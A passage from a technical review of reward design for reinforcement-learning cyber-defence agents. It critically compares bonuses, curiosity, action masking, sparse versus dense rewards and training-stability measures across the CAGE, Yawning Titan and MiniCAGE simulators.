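The second experiment added a bonus of 0.1 or 1 whenever the original reward was zero. The small gains against B-line were not statistically significant, and neither bonus helped against Meander.

In theory, the larger bonus changes the agent's incentives considerably. The agent now earns +1 per step for a clean network and −0.1 for one with a single compromised user host, so a successful restoration becomes worthwhile on the next step instead of after about ten. The scores barely changed, perhaps because the agents rarely had to choose whether to restore a host, or because both options scored about the same on the original scale.

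Bates and colleagues conclude that the bonus did not lead agents to game the reward, for example by avoiding scans of machines that might be infected. However, avoiding scans could not have reduced the penalties in CAGE 2, because the simulator bases them on the machines the attacker holds, whether or not the defender has noticed. The result is therefore little evidence of how agents would behave if the reward were computed from detected intrusions.

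### Curiosity

The third experiment kept the original penalties and added an intrinsic reward, which comes from the agent's own software and not from the environment. The method, an intrinsic curiosity module that Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, rewards an agent for reaching situations it failed to predict. One neural network compresses each observation $s_t$ into a list of features, $\phi(s_t)$. A second, the inverse model, uses the features before and after a step to guess which action the agent took. Training it pushes the features to keep whatever the agent's actions affect and to drop unrelated noise. A third, the forward model, predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The bonus depends on how wrong that prediction is:

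$$r^{(i)}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction and $\eta$, set to 0.01, scales the bonus. The agent learned from 0.9 times the environment's reward plus 0.1 times the bonus. As the forward model improves, familiar outcomes earn a smaller bonus, which gives the agent an incentive to try something new.

The curious agents scored about two points below the baseline against each attacker, with nearly twice the standard deviation. Raising $\eta$ to 1 in a single extra model did not help. Bates and colleagues suggest that the baseline had already learned every strategy its observations and network size allowed. Curiosity may also suit defenders poorly, because their job is to keep the network in a familiar state and many of the surprises they meet are intrusions.

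Two of the three researchers, Hicks and Mavroudis, had earlier reported gains from curiosity as members of the team that won the first CAGE challenge and came third in the second. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's entry in the second challenge and reports that curiosity helped against B-line but not against Meander. B-line takes nearly the same route every time, so a defender trained against it sees few situations and can overfit to them, while Meander's wandering already forces the defender to explore.

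The evidence for the gain from curiosity is mainly the highest reward reached during training. That maximum stalled at about −9 without curiosity, while agents with curiosity reached about −1. However, a maximum reflects the luckiest episodes, and two of the three agents with curiosity also received an extra input indicating whether their last action had worked. The final evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of curiosity because it includes no agent trained against B-line without it.

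Bates and colleagues offer two reasons why the gain disappeared. The fixed decoy rule left less to explore, and the bug fixes may have removed odd strategies that depended on simulator faults. They did not test these explanations by removing the decoy rule or running the curious agent on the old software.

### Curriculum learning and action masking

Designers can also make learning easier without changing the reward. In curriculum learning, the agent practises on easy versions of the task before moving to harder ones. Action masking blocks actions that make no sense in the current situation. It adds a very large negative number to the policy network's score for each blocked action, which reduces the chance of choosing it to almost zero.

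*Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods in IPMSRL, a simulator of a ship's control system for propulsion and chilled water. The defender can contain an infected machine, clean it, recover it or wait. An episode ends when the defender removes every infection, when the attacker holds every critical machine, or after 50 steps. In the hard setting, each machine has a 3% chance of a false alarm per step, the monitoring misses an infection a quarter of the time, a quarter of the defender's actions fail, and alerts for the early stages of an attack arrive up to two steps late.

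The researchers trained PPO agents for 2.5 million steps, with four runs per condition, and compared their average episode rewards with those of a defender following hand-written rules.

| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| Plain PPO | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| PPO with action masking | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| PPO with curriculum learning | – | – | −0.569 |
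| PPO with both | – | – | 0.137 |

The curriculum agent moved to the medium setting after 850,000 steps and to the hard one after 1.7 million. It had less than a third as much practice on the hard task as plain PPO but did much better. Masking produced a slightly lower score but reached it in under a million steps.

Neither method changes which outcomes are rewarded, but a mask can rule out the best policy. One of the masks stops the defender from containing or cleaning a machine that has no alert. Since the monitoring often misses infections, a good defender might sometimes need to contain a machine on suspicion. Wilson and colleagues note that the masks must stay in place after training, because the agent has learned to act only with them. Four runs is a small sample, and the plain PPO baseline may depend on its settings. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology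 Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the simulator, found that tuning the settings greatly improved training.

### Separate objectives and constraints

A single reward fixes the trade-off between security and disruption before training starts. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) kept the two parts of the CAGE 2 reward separate. One part penalised the attacker's access to machines, and the other penalised restorations and disruption of the operational server. Their version of PPO estimated an advantage for each part and combined the two advantages with chosen weights.

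On an enlarged CAGE 2 network with 512-step episodes and the Meander attacker, the two-part method learned about 30% faster than ordinary PPO and ended with about 17% higher reward, averaged over 10 runs. With equal weights, both methods have the same goal, because the advantages for two rewards add up to the advantage for their sum. The gain must therefore come from how the agent learns. O'Driscoll and colleagues suggest that one part may be much easier to learn than the other, and their training curves show the disruption part settling first.

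The researchers then trained 11 policies, each with a different weighting of the full CAGE 2 reward against a measure of how many services a simulated employee could reach. The policy at one extreme averaged −687 for defence and 2,360 for access. An intermediate policy averaged −1,159 and 4,817, roughly doubling access for a moderate loss of security. The policy at the other extreme raised access only slightly more, to 5,498, while its defence score fell to −4,577. Choosing among policies with known results is easier for a designer than guessing penalties in advance.

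Training a separate policy for each set of weights takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried a single network that takes the desired scores as an input. Its behaviour hardly changed when they asked for different scores. The method treats high-scoring episodes as examples to follow, but in a noisy environment it cannot separate high scores due to luck from those due to good decisions.

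Some requirements are better stated as limits. In *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021), a PPO agent proposes an action, and a logic solver checks it against rules such as an energy budget for intrusion detectors. If the action breaks a rule, the agent receives a penalty and proposes another before any action is taken on the network. In simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices, agents with this check earned 17% to 70% more reward than agents without it. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of blocking bad actions from that of the extra penalties as feedback.

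### Rewards written by language models

Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite an expert's reward table for a 15-host simulator called Cyberwheel. The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The expert's table subtracted 20 points for each decoy. When the researchers asked for a more proactive defender, the model replaced this penalty with a 20-point bonus and added a 5-point penalty for doing nothing. After they asked for decoys to carry some penalty, it produced a second table that subtracted 5 points for placing a decoy or doing nothing.

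The experiments measured how long the attacker took to do damage, which is a fairer test than comparing total rewards from different reward tables. Each figure below is a number of steps, and the attacker took longer than that in 95% of 50 evaluation episodes.

| Attacker's label | Expert's table | First model-written table | Second model-written table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 11 | 11 |
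| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The labels are misleading, because all three attackers follow the same script and differ only in the points their actions contribute to the defender's training reward. The experiment therefore compares nine reward designs against one attacker, and the results do not support Mukherjee and colleagues' proposal that a defender switch policies when it meets a stealthy opponent. Each figure also depends on the worst two or three episodes out of 50. The generous decoy bonus is still a useful warning. Against the baseline attacker, it led to many more decoys, but the attacker did damage sooner than under the expert's table.

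In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) used a language model during training to recommend responses to newly compromised machines. The PPO agent received a bonus of up to 0.01 when its own choice matched a recommended action or a related one. The table gives average scores after 300,000 training steps, including the score for the best of three strengths of potential-based shaping.

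| Challenge and attacker | Plain PPO | Potential-based shaping | Language-model advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Potential-based shaping ended below plain PPO in three of the four settings. This is consistent with the theory, which doesn't guarantee faster learning. The potential here came from the defender's observations, and such a potential can discourage scanning early in training.

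The evidence for the language model is weaker than it looks in the table. When the model gave no advice on a newly compromised machine, the software by default rewarded restoring it, and Martinez and colleagues did not test that simple rule alone. The bonus also relied on a breakdown of the reward to identify compromised machines, which may have given it better information than the observations used for shaping. Each evaluation covered only 20 episodes. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, or 3,000 episodes, so part of the advantage may be faster learning that longer training would erase.

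### One attacker at a time, one score

All the experiments in this section used scripted attackers, so a defender could do well by learning how a particular script behaves. The best defender that Foley and colleagues trained only against B-line averaged −13.0 against that attacker and −269.6 against Meander. The 2023 shaping results come from a single network layout, with separate models for each attacker, so they cannot show whether a reward produces defenders that can cope with an unfamiliar network or an adaptive opponent.

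Most of these studies also rely on total episode reward, which can be the same for very different failures. In CAGE 2, a score of about −40 could mean that the attacker held four extra user machines for 100 steps or disrupted the operational server four times. Scoring every agent on the original reward makes the designs comparable, but it also treats the original penalties as the goal. If an altered reward came closer to what a network's owner wants, training on it could still lower the original score and look like a failure. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* uses a ground truth score that doesn't depend on the penalties.

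*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of the fourth CAGE challenge, found that the simulator subtracts a point each time a team orders its defenders to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the documentation's reward tables. The challenge ranks entries by average episode reward, so this penalty can lower the ranking of a team whose defenders restore machines often.

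## Experiments comparing sparse and dense rewards for network defence

To compare agents trained on different rewards, researchers need a score that doesn't depend on any of those rewards. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* shows how much this can matter in the fourth CAGE challenge. In its experiment, a hand-written rule supervised KEEP, one of the leading trained defenders. By KEEP's own criterion, 65% of the rule's restorations were correct, compared with 46% of KEEP's, and the rule recovered more machines. It still scored 333 points worse, almost entirely because of the penalty for ordering restorations, which applies even when the defender is too busy to carry out the order. That penalty makes up 41% of KEEP's losses.

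### The ground truth score

In their 2026 study, Bates and colleagues count compromised nodes instead. Their ground truth score for step $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

where $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised nodes partway through the step and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number at its end. In the paper's example, three nodes are compromised in the middle of a step, and the blue agent restores one of them before the step is over. A reward computed at the end would count two compromised nodes, but the ground truth score is 3. The published figures are averages over all steps, and lower is better.

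This score also depends on judgements about what matters. It counts every node equally and does not penalise the defender's actions, so a defender can restore a machine on every step without being penalised for interrupting the people who use it. Calculating the score requires the simulator's record of which nodes the attacker actually controls, so Bates and colleagues intend it for training and evaluation only.

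The shorter 2025 version of the study, *Less is more?*, describes its score as a penalty of 1 for any step on which a node is compromised. But its results go as low as −26 per step, so the score must also depend on how many nodes are compromised. Many of its results reappear in the 2026 paper with the sign reversed, so the two publications share training runs and their agreement is not an independent replication.

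### Five rewards

The experiments compare three sparse rewards and two dense ones. The table shows what the defender receives on each step.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
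| Sparse positive-negative | both of the above | both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | not tested |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, −0.5 for restoring a node, −0.25 for placing a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | the default CAGE 2 reward |

The attacker in MiniCAGE always keeps its starting host, so the condition "no node is compromised" presumably excludes that host. Bates and colleagues designed the complex dense reward for Yawning Titan as a charitable version of the engineered rewards in published gyms. It has fewer terms than Yawning Titan's own reward and lacks some of that reward's stranger features, such as the bonus for doing nothing.

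The researchers trained defenders in Yawning Titan on line-shaped networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes, with and without the decoy action, and with three different orders of red and blue moves. With five reward functions, this gave 150 conditions. They ran PPO 25 times in each condition, producing 3,750 trained defenders, and tested each defender over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Training lasted from 500,000 steps on the smallest network to 2.5 million on the largest. They then repeated the experiments that included decoys with DQN, and trained further agents with both algorithms in MiniCAGE.

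Bates and colleagues trained agents on every reward with essentially the default settings of a standard software library, and did not search for better ones. Using the same settings treats the rewards equally in one sense, but the defaults may suit some rewards better than others.

### Results

The table gives average ground truth scores. The Yawning Titan figures combine all network sizes and orders of moves.

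| Training reward | Yawning Titan, PPO, with decoys | Yawning Titan, PPO, no decoys | Yawning Titan, DQN, with decoys | MiniCAGE, PPO | MiniCAGE, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.12 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 4.58 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.03 | 5.44 | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 5.84 | 3.80 | – | – |
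| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 9.92 | 5.98 | 2.77 | 2.75 |

The average score of 6.21 for the complex dense reward is uncertain. The paper's scores by network size average 7.63 for that reward, but they include 8.73 on a five-node network, where the score cannot exceed 5. Replacing 8.73 with about 1.65 would bring the average to 6.21. With either average, the reward does much worse than the two leading sparse rewards.

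On two-node networks with decoys, PPO agents scored between 0.60 and 1.19 with every reward tested. As the networks grew from 5 to 20 nodes, the score for the dense negative reward rose from 1.28 to 8.19, while the score for the sparse positive-negative reward stayed below 1.

The next table shows the PPO results with decoys at 50 nodes. The figures in brackets are the number of runs, out of 25, that reached the best possible score. Bates and colleagues did not calculate the best possible score for the random order.

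| Training reward | Red moves first | Blue moves first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 (25) | 0.81 (24) | 18.04 |
| Sparse positive | 0.90 (25) | 1.36 (23) | 26.98 |
| Complex dense negative | 10.05 (0) | 6.71 (0) | 31.44 |
| Dense negative | 12.53 (0) | 8.42 (0) | 32.39 |
| Sparse negative | 22.84 (0) | 24.33 (0) | 33.10 |

When the attacker (red) moves first, the defender (blue) can do no better than restore each lost node immediately. Because the attacker strikes on 90% of its moves, the best score is 0.9. When the defender moves first, it can block the attack with a decoy, so the best score is 0.

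Under the "random" order, the simulator randomly chooses whether the attacker or defender moves first in the first step of each episode, then alternates. The attacker therefore often moves twice in a row, at the end of one step and the start of the next. A defender without decoys that restores a compromised node at every turn would face an average of 0.9 compromised nodes in one step and 1.8 in the next, for an overall score of about 1.35. The best agents on ten-node networks without decoys scored 1.34, about the same as this simple rule.

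At 50 nodes, most agents did far worse under the random order. If each attack takes one more node, an undefended network loses all 50 nodes in about 56 steps and scores about 36. Agents trained on the two dense rewards scored 31 and 32, little better than no defence. The sparse positive and sparse positive-negative agents averaged 27 and 18, although the best run of each reached 0.94.

This one condition accounts for two thirds of the sparse positive reward's total across the 15 combinations of size and order, and for most of the gap between it and the sparse positive-negative reward, so the averages in the first results table are a poor guide to choosing between them. At ten nodes with blue moving first and decoys available, all 25 runs with the sparse positive reward reached the best possible score, compared with 18 for the sparse positive-negative reward.

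Bates and colleagues recommend the random order as the default for evaluation, since real attackers don't take turns. However, they trained and tested each agent under the same order, so their results show how hard it is to learn under each order, but not how an agent trained under one order would perform under another.

### Why the sparse negative reward fails

Bates and colleagues attribute the poor results of the sparse negative reward to the defender receiving fewer penalties to learn from as it improves, because it loses the whole network less often. Once it can reliably protect one node, every episode has a total reward of zero, so PPO has no basis for preferring one action to another.

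They expect the same problem in other security tasks that depend on a bad outcome for the defender. One example is training an attacker to find requests that overload a web application. As the attacker improves, the application spends more time offline, so the attacker collects less reward per hour of training.

The reward is also the wrong objective. On a 50-node network, a defender that loses 49 nodes receives the same reward as one that loses none. With red moving first and decoys available, agents trained on this reward averaged 0.0 per episode across the five network sizes, yet their ground truth score was 9.3. More training would not have helped, because 0.0 is the highest reward available.

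The same penalty can still be useful when added to the sparse positive reward. The penalty distinguishes a lost network from a partly defended one, and the positive reward for a clean network gives the agent an incentive to keep improving after the penalties stop.

### When dense rewards win

*Less is more?* reports one setting in which the dense negative reward did better than the sparse positive one. In this setting, the blue agent moves first and has no decoys. The table gives the ground truth scores, with the sign changed to match the 2026 paper.

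| Nodes | Sparse positive | Dense negative | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 3.59 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 6.10 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 | 10.64 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 | 26.48 |

In this setting, the attacker moves last in each step. The simulator computes the reward after that move, so the network can be clean at that point only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. Even a perfect defender gets only about 10 points in a 100-step episode, at random steps.

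An imperfect defender may earn almost none of the sparse positive reward. It can restore one node per step while the attacker takes an average of 0.9, so the number of compromised nodes falls by only a tenth of a node per step. Once the attacker holds ten nodes, the defender needs about 100 steps, the whole episode, to clean the network. On a small network, the attacker soon runs out of nodes to take, so the defender can't fall far behind. On a large one, an early mistake can prevent the defender from earning the sparse positive reward for the rest of the episode. But the dense negative reward improves by a point each time the defender restores a node, however many others are still compromised.

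Decoys remove the difficulty because they let the defender stop an attack before it succeeds. When the defender moved first and could use decoys, agents trained with the sparse positive reward averaged a perfect score of 0 on every network of up to 20 nodes.

Adding the sparse negative penalty also helps. The 2025 paper did not test the combined reward, but in the 2026 results for ten nodes without decoys, all 25 sparse positive-negative runs reached the best possible score of 0.90. At 50 nodes, the combined reward scored about 1.43, compared with 8.30 for the dense negative reward. (The paper prints 14.31, but its own averages imply 1.43.) In a further experiment at ten nodes, Bates and colleagues changed how PPO limits its updates and adjusted some settings, and the sparse positive reward alone also reached the optimum in every run. The 2025 reversal therefore resulted from the interaction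 between one sparse reward and one version of PPO, and dense rewards do not always perform better when a clean network is rare.

The DQN results contain another exception. With blue moving first and decoys available, the dense negative reward averaged 0.77 across all network sizes, compared with 1.25 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 2.12 for the sparse positive one. This conflicts with the paper's statement that one of the two sparse rewards was best in every Yawning Titan configuration. However, the ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for these averages have upper bounds between 2 and 3.

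### A failure to learn

The dense negative reward's poor results are surprising because this reward measures almost the same thing as the ground truth score. Both count compromised nodes, and they differ only in how they treat nodes that are compromised partway through a step and clean by its end. A defender that restores every node immediately would do as well as possible on both.

When red moved first, the sparse positive agents earned the full 100 points per episode, which means that no node was compromised at the end of any step. Such a defence could therefore be learned, and it would have earned 0, the highest possible total, under the dense negative reward. Agents trained on that reward instead averaged −493 with decoys and −647 without.

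The same comparison works for the complex dense reward. A defender that ended every step with a clean network could lose at most 50 points per episode to action penalties, even if it restored a node at every step. Agents trained on that reward averaged about −660. In both cases, defenders trained on a different reward would have scored higher on the dense reward than the agents trained on it. The main problem was therefore in learning, since the dense rewards already gave the right behaviour a higher score.

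One plausible cause is the size of the dense penalties. A defender that has lost all 50 nodes receives −50 per step, or about −3,200 over 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, whereas the sparse positive return never exceeds 63. The 2023 experiments with rescaled penalties showed that PPO can learn a much worse policy when only the scale of the rewards changes. In the version of PPO used here, large errors in the critic's estimates also reduce how much the policy can change. Bates and colleagues demonstrated this by adding constants to the sparse reward, and large dense penalties could well have the same effect.

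A fairer test of dense rewards would keep their size constant as the network grows. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) trained Yawning Titan defenders on such a reward, the share of nodes that are not compromised:

$$R_t = \frac{N - N^c_t}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes and $N^c_t$ the number compromised at step $t$. This reward changes with every node gained or lost, but it always lies between 0 and 1. Bates and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. In their experiments, two sparse rewards beat two dense rewards under default settings, but these results don't separate the effect of density from the effect of scale.

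The choice of algorithm also affected the scores. With decoys, switching from PPO to DQN reduced the dense negative reward's average score from 6.29 to 3.80. Under the random order, the same switch reduced the sparse positive reward's score from 6.91 to 1.42.

### A closer contest in MiniCAGE

In MiniCAGE, the defenders faced only the B-line attacker. With PPO, agents trained on the sparse positive reward averaged 1.29 compromised hosts (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.34), and those trained on the default reward averaged 1.41 (1.31 to 1.51). The intervals overlap slightly, and the difference of 0.12 hosts is barely statistically significant. The sparse positive-negative reward averaged 1.35, which is not statistically distinguishable from the default. The rewards ranked in the same order with DQN, and the gap was similarly small.

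In their lay summary for the conference, Bates and colleagues claim that the advantage of sparse rewards grows with the size and realism of the environment. The Yawning Titan results support the claim about size, at least for line-shaped networks. The claim about realism has much weaker support, because the advantage is smaller in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two gyms.

The ground truth score is also a less natural measure here because it counts a user's workstation and the operational server equally, whereas the default reward gives much more weight to the server. Agents trained on the default reward were therefore pursuing a somewhat different goal. Measured by the default reward, they averaged −0.99 per step, almost the same as the sparse positive-negative agents at −1.01. The sparse positive agents averaged −1.37, partly because the attacker disrupted the server more often, but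 their median of −0.97 was better than the −1.09 for agents trained on the default reward.

These figures suggest that the baseline may be weak. An average of −0.99 per step is −99 over an episode. Against the same attacker, the retrained competition winner from the 2023 study lost about 16 points, and the plain PPO agents that Martinez and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps lost about 21.5. Bates and colleagues trained their MiniCAGE agents for much longer, 2.5 million steps. The comparison is rough, because the other two studies used different versions of the simulator and the competition winner had a fixed rule for placing decoys. But a difference this large suggests that the default reward can produce much better defenders than those in the 2026 experiment. A stronger baseline might remove the small advantage of the sparse positive reward, though the sparse agents might also improve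 if trained with equal care.

### Rewards at the end of an episode

A good defender can receive the sparse positive reward on all 100 steps of an episode. In a five-node experiment, agents learned faster from this reward than from the dense one, and *Less is more?* describes its incentives as comparatively infrequent when discussing that experiment. Red moved first, so the defender could earn the reward from the first step by restoring one node. These results therefore provide little evidence about a reward given once, after the last step.

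Bates and colleagues point out that sparse rewards work well in their experiments partly because each episode begins in or near the goal state, a clean network. They do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general. If a defender without decoys started after the attacker had taken 25 nodes, and recovered a net 0.1 nodes per step, it would need about 250 steps to earn its first sparse positive reward, but the episodes last only 100 steps.

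Some defence studies have included a reward at the end of the episode without isolating its effect. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* takes its reward from Collyer and colleagues (2022), who also gave +100 when an episode reached its maximum length and −100 when the attacker took a high-value node. The later study dropped both terms because its episodes had a fixed length and its networks had no high-value nodes. Every defender would have collected the +100 in a fixed-length episode, so it could not have affected which policy was best.

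Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, based rewards only on the game's final outcome. Their game takes place on a network of four components, one of which is the attacker's own computer. In each round, the attacker scans or attacks a component, and the defender strengthens a component's protection or its ability to detect attacks. The attacker wins by taking the component that holds the data, and the defender wins by detecting an attack. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1.

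Defenders trained with a variant of PPO against a fixed attacker quickly converged on effective policies, although their results varied more than those of attackers trained against a fixed defender. When both sides learned at once, their policies converged in the two scenarios with strong initial defences. In the scenario with weak defences, the policies oscillated with growing amplitude, which Hammar and Stadler attribute to each side overfitting to its current opponent.

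The experiment shows that a defender can learn from the final outcome alone on a very small network. Each training run had 20 million rounds of play, eight times as many as the longest runs in Yawning Titan. Hammar and Stadler did not also train defenders with rewards during the game, so their results can't show how much the delayed reward hindered learning. No published study appears to have compared per-step and episode-end rewards on the same network-defence task.

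## How the reward affects the stability of training

An average over many training runs can hide large differences between them. On the 50-node network with decoys and the defender moving first, agents trained on the sparse positive reward averaged 1.36 compromised nodes. Since 23 of the 25 runs reached the perfect score of 0, the other two must have averaged about 17. A designer who trained only one agent would have had an 8% chance of such a failure.

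Bates and colleagues claim that sparse rewards make training more reliable and improve the final defence, and their lay summary describes the agents as "far more reproducibly trained". Their figures support part of this claim, but one of their measures depends on the size of the rewards, and another doesn't account for how far apart the runs are.

### Measures of stability and risk

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of measures for comparing learning algorithms. Bates and colleagues adapted three of them to compare rewards.

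**Dispersion across time** measures how much performance fluctuates within one training run. The experimenter records the agent's average episode reward, $R_t$, at regular intervals and calculates the change since the previous record. The measure is the interquartile range (IQR) of these changes, the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles, within a sliding window of $w$ records:

$$d_t = R_t - R_{t-1}, \qquad \mathrm{DT}_t = \mathrm{IQR}(d_{t-w+1}, \dots, d_t)$$

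The result for a run is the average over its windows. Because the measure uses changes in reward, steady improvement does not count as instability. For example, rewards of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 rise by 20 each time, so the dispersion is 0. Rewards of 0, 40, 30, 70, 60 and 100 have the same start and end, but the changes alternate between +40 and −10, so the dispersion is 50.

**Dispersion across runs** measures how much separate training runs differ. Chan and colleagues use the interquartile range of the runs' rewards. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* introduces a normalised form, based on each run's average reward $\bar R_i$ over the last fifth of training:

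$$\mathrm{DR}' = \mathrm{IQR}\left(\frac{\bar R_1 - \mu}{\sigma}, \dots, \frac{\bar R_I - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the number of runs. The paper does not define $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but they are presumably the mean and standard deviation across those runs.

**Conditional value at risk** is the average of the worst cases. For a quantity $X$ where low values are bad,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

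where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of cases fall below. Bates and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.05, so for an agent tested over 1,000 episodes the measure is the average of the worst 50. If a defender loses one host in 950 episodes and ten in the other 50, its mean is 1.45 and its worst-case figure is 10. The ground truth score counts compromised nodes, so its worst cases are the highest 5%.

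The table gives the results for PPO, with decoys available in Yawning Titan. Lower is better in every column, and dispersion across time is in thousandths.

| Training reward | Yawning Titan: across time | Yawning Titan: across runs (DR′) | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: across time | MiniCAGE: across runs (DR′) | MiniCAGE: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.08 | 0.19 | 2.16 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 2.93 |
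| Sparse positive | 0.11 | 0.12 | 2.87 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 3.11 |
| Complex dense negative | 2.45 | 0.31 | 6.52 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 2.02 |
| Dense negative | 2.33 | 0.12 | 6.60 | – | – | – |
| Sparse negative | 0.09 | 0.17 | 10.90 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 3.64 |

The sparse negative reward produced some of the steadiest training but also the worst defenders. In MiniCAGE, it had the lowest dispersion on both measures because the training curves flattened once the penalties stopped.

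Chan and colleagues also found that better-performing algorithms can be less stable. They compared five algorithms, including PPO, on simulated robots, with 30 runs for each task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but did relatively poorly on the measures of how consistently a trained policy performs. Among versions of DQN that learned to play 60 Atari games, Rainbow had better median performance than IQN, but IQN was more reliable on many of the measures.

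### Fluctuation and the size of the reward

In Yawning Titan, dispersion across time was 20 to 30 times higher for the dense rewards than for the sparse ones. The gap was at least as large without decoys, where dispersion was between 0.05 and 0.09 for the sparse rewards and close to 3 for the dense ones.

But this measure depends on the size of the reward. If every reward in the earlier example were ten times larger, the dispersion would rise from 50 to 500, even though the agent's behaviour would be the same. Chan and colleagues therefore advise dividing by the range of performance, which they define as the difference between the starting performance and the 95th percentile. Bates and colleagues don't mention doing this for dispersion across time, so they most likely compared raw rewards. On the largest network, the dense negative reward can reach −50 per step, while the sparse positive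 reward is always 0 or 1.

*Less is more?* reports results by network size, so the dense figures can be roughly corrected by dividing them by the number of nodes. Both rewards then have a range of one point per step. The table shows dispersion across time, in thousandths, when the defender moves first.

| Nodes | Sparse positive, no decoys | Dense, no decoys | Dense per node, no decoys | Sparse positive, decoys | Dense, decoys | Dense per node, decoys |
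|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.46 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 5.94 | 0.30 | 0 | 4.67 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 12.10 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 4.90 | 0.10 |

Without decoys, the raw figure for the dense reward rises more than sixtyfold between 2 and 50 nodes, but the corrected figure rises only from 0.10 to 0.24. After the correction, the dense reward is steadier than the sparse one on the two smallest networks and less steady on the others. The sparse agents' very low figures at 20 and 50 nodes are not a good result, because most of those agents defended the network badly and rarely earned the reward.

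With decoys, the sparse positive runs barely fluctuated on networks of up to 20 nodes, where the agents also learned a perfect defence. At 50 nodes, the correction reversed the ranking, and the sparse runs fluctuated nearly ten times as much as the dense ones.

When the attacker moves first, the figure for the sparse reward is 0 at every network size, with or without decoys. The sparse-reward agents reached the maximum reward and stayed there. The figure for the dense reward reaches 14.97 at 50 nodes without decoys, or 0.30 per node. Scale cannot explain this gap, because rescaling the dense figure could not make it zero.

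The MiniCAGE results also suggest that the scale of the reward affects stability. Agents trained on the default reward ended at about −1 per step, similar in size to the maximum of +1 under the sparse positive reward. With PPO, dispersion across time was only 1.6 times higher for the default reward than for the sparse positive reward, and with DQN it was 1.3 times higher.

A better comparison would measure fluctuations in the ground truth score, which has the same scale for every reward. *Less is more?* plots this score during training only for its five-node experiment, and Bates and colleagues describe the sparse positive agents' progress there as steadier. They do not report the spread of this score for any setting.

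### Differences between runs

The normalised dispersion across runs is divided by the standard deviation across runs, which removes the effect of reward size but also removes the dispersion it is supposed to measure. The table shows three invented sets of five runs.

| Final rewards | Interquartile range | Standard deviation | DR′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.41 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 40 | 28.3 | 1.41 |
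| 0, 92, 94, 96, 98 | 4 | 38.1 | 0.11 |

The runs in the second set differ ten times as much as those in the first, yet DR′ is the same. In the third set, one run has failed completely, yet DR′ falls to less than a tenth of its earlier value, which wrongly suggests that training has become more reproducible.

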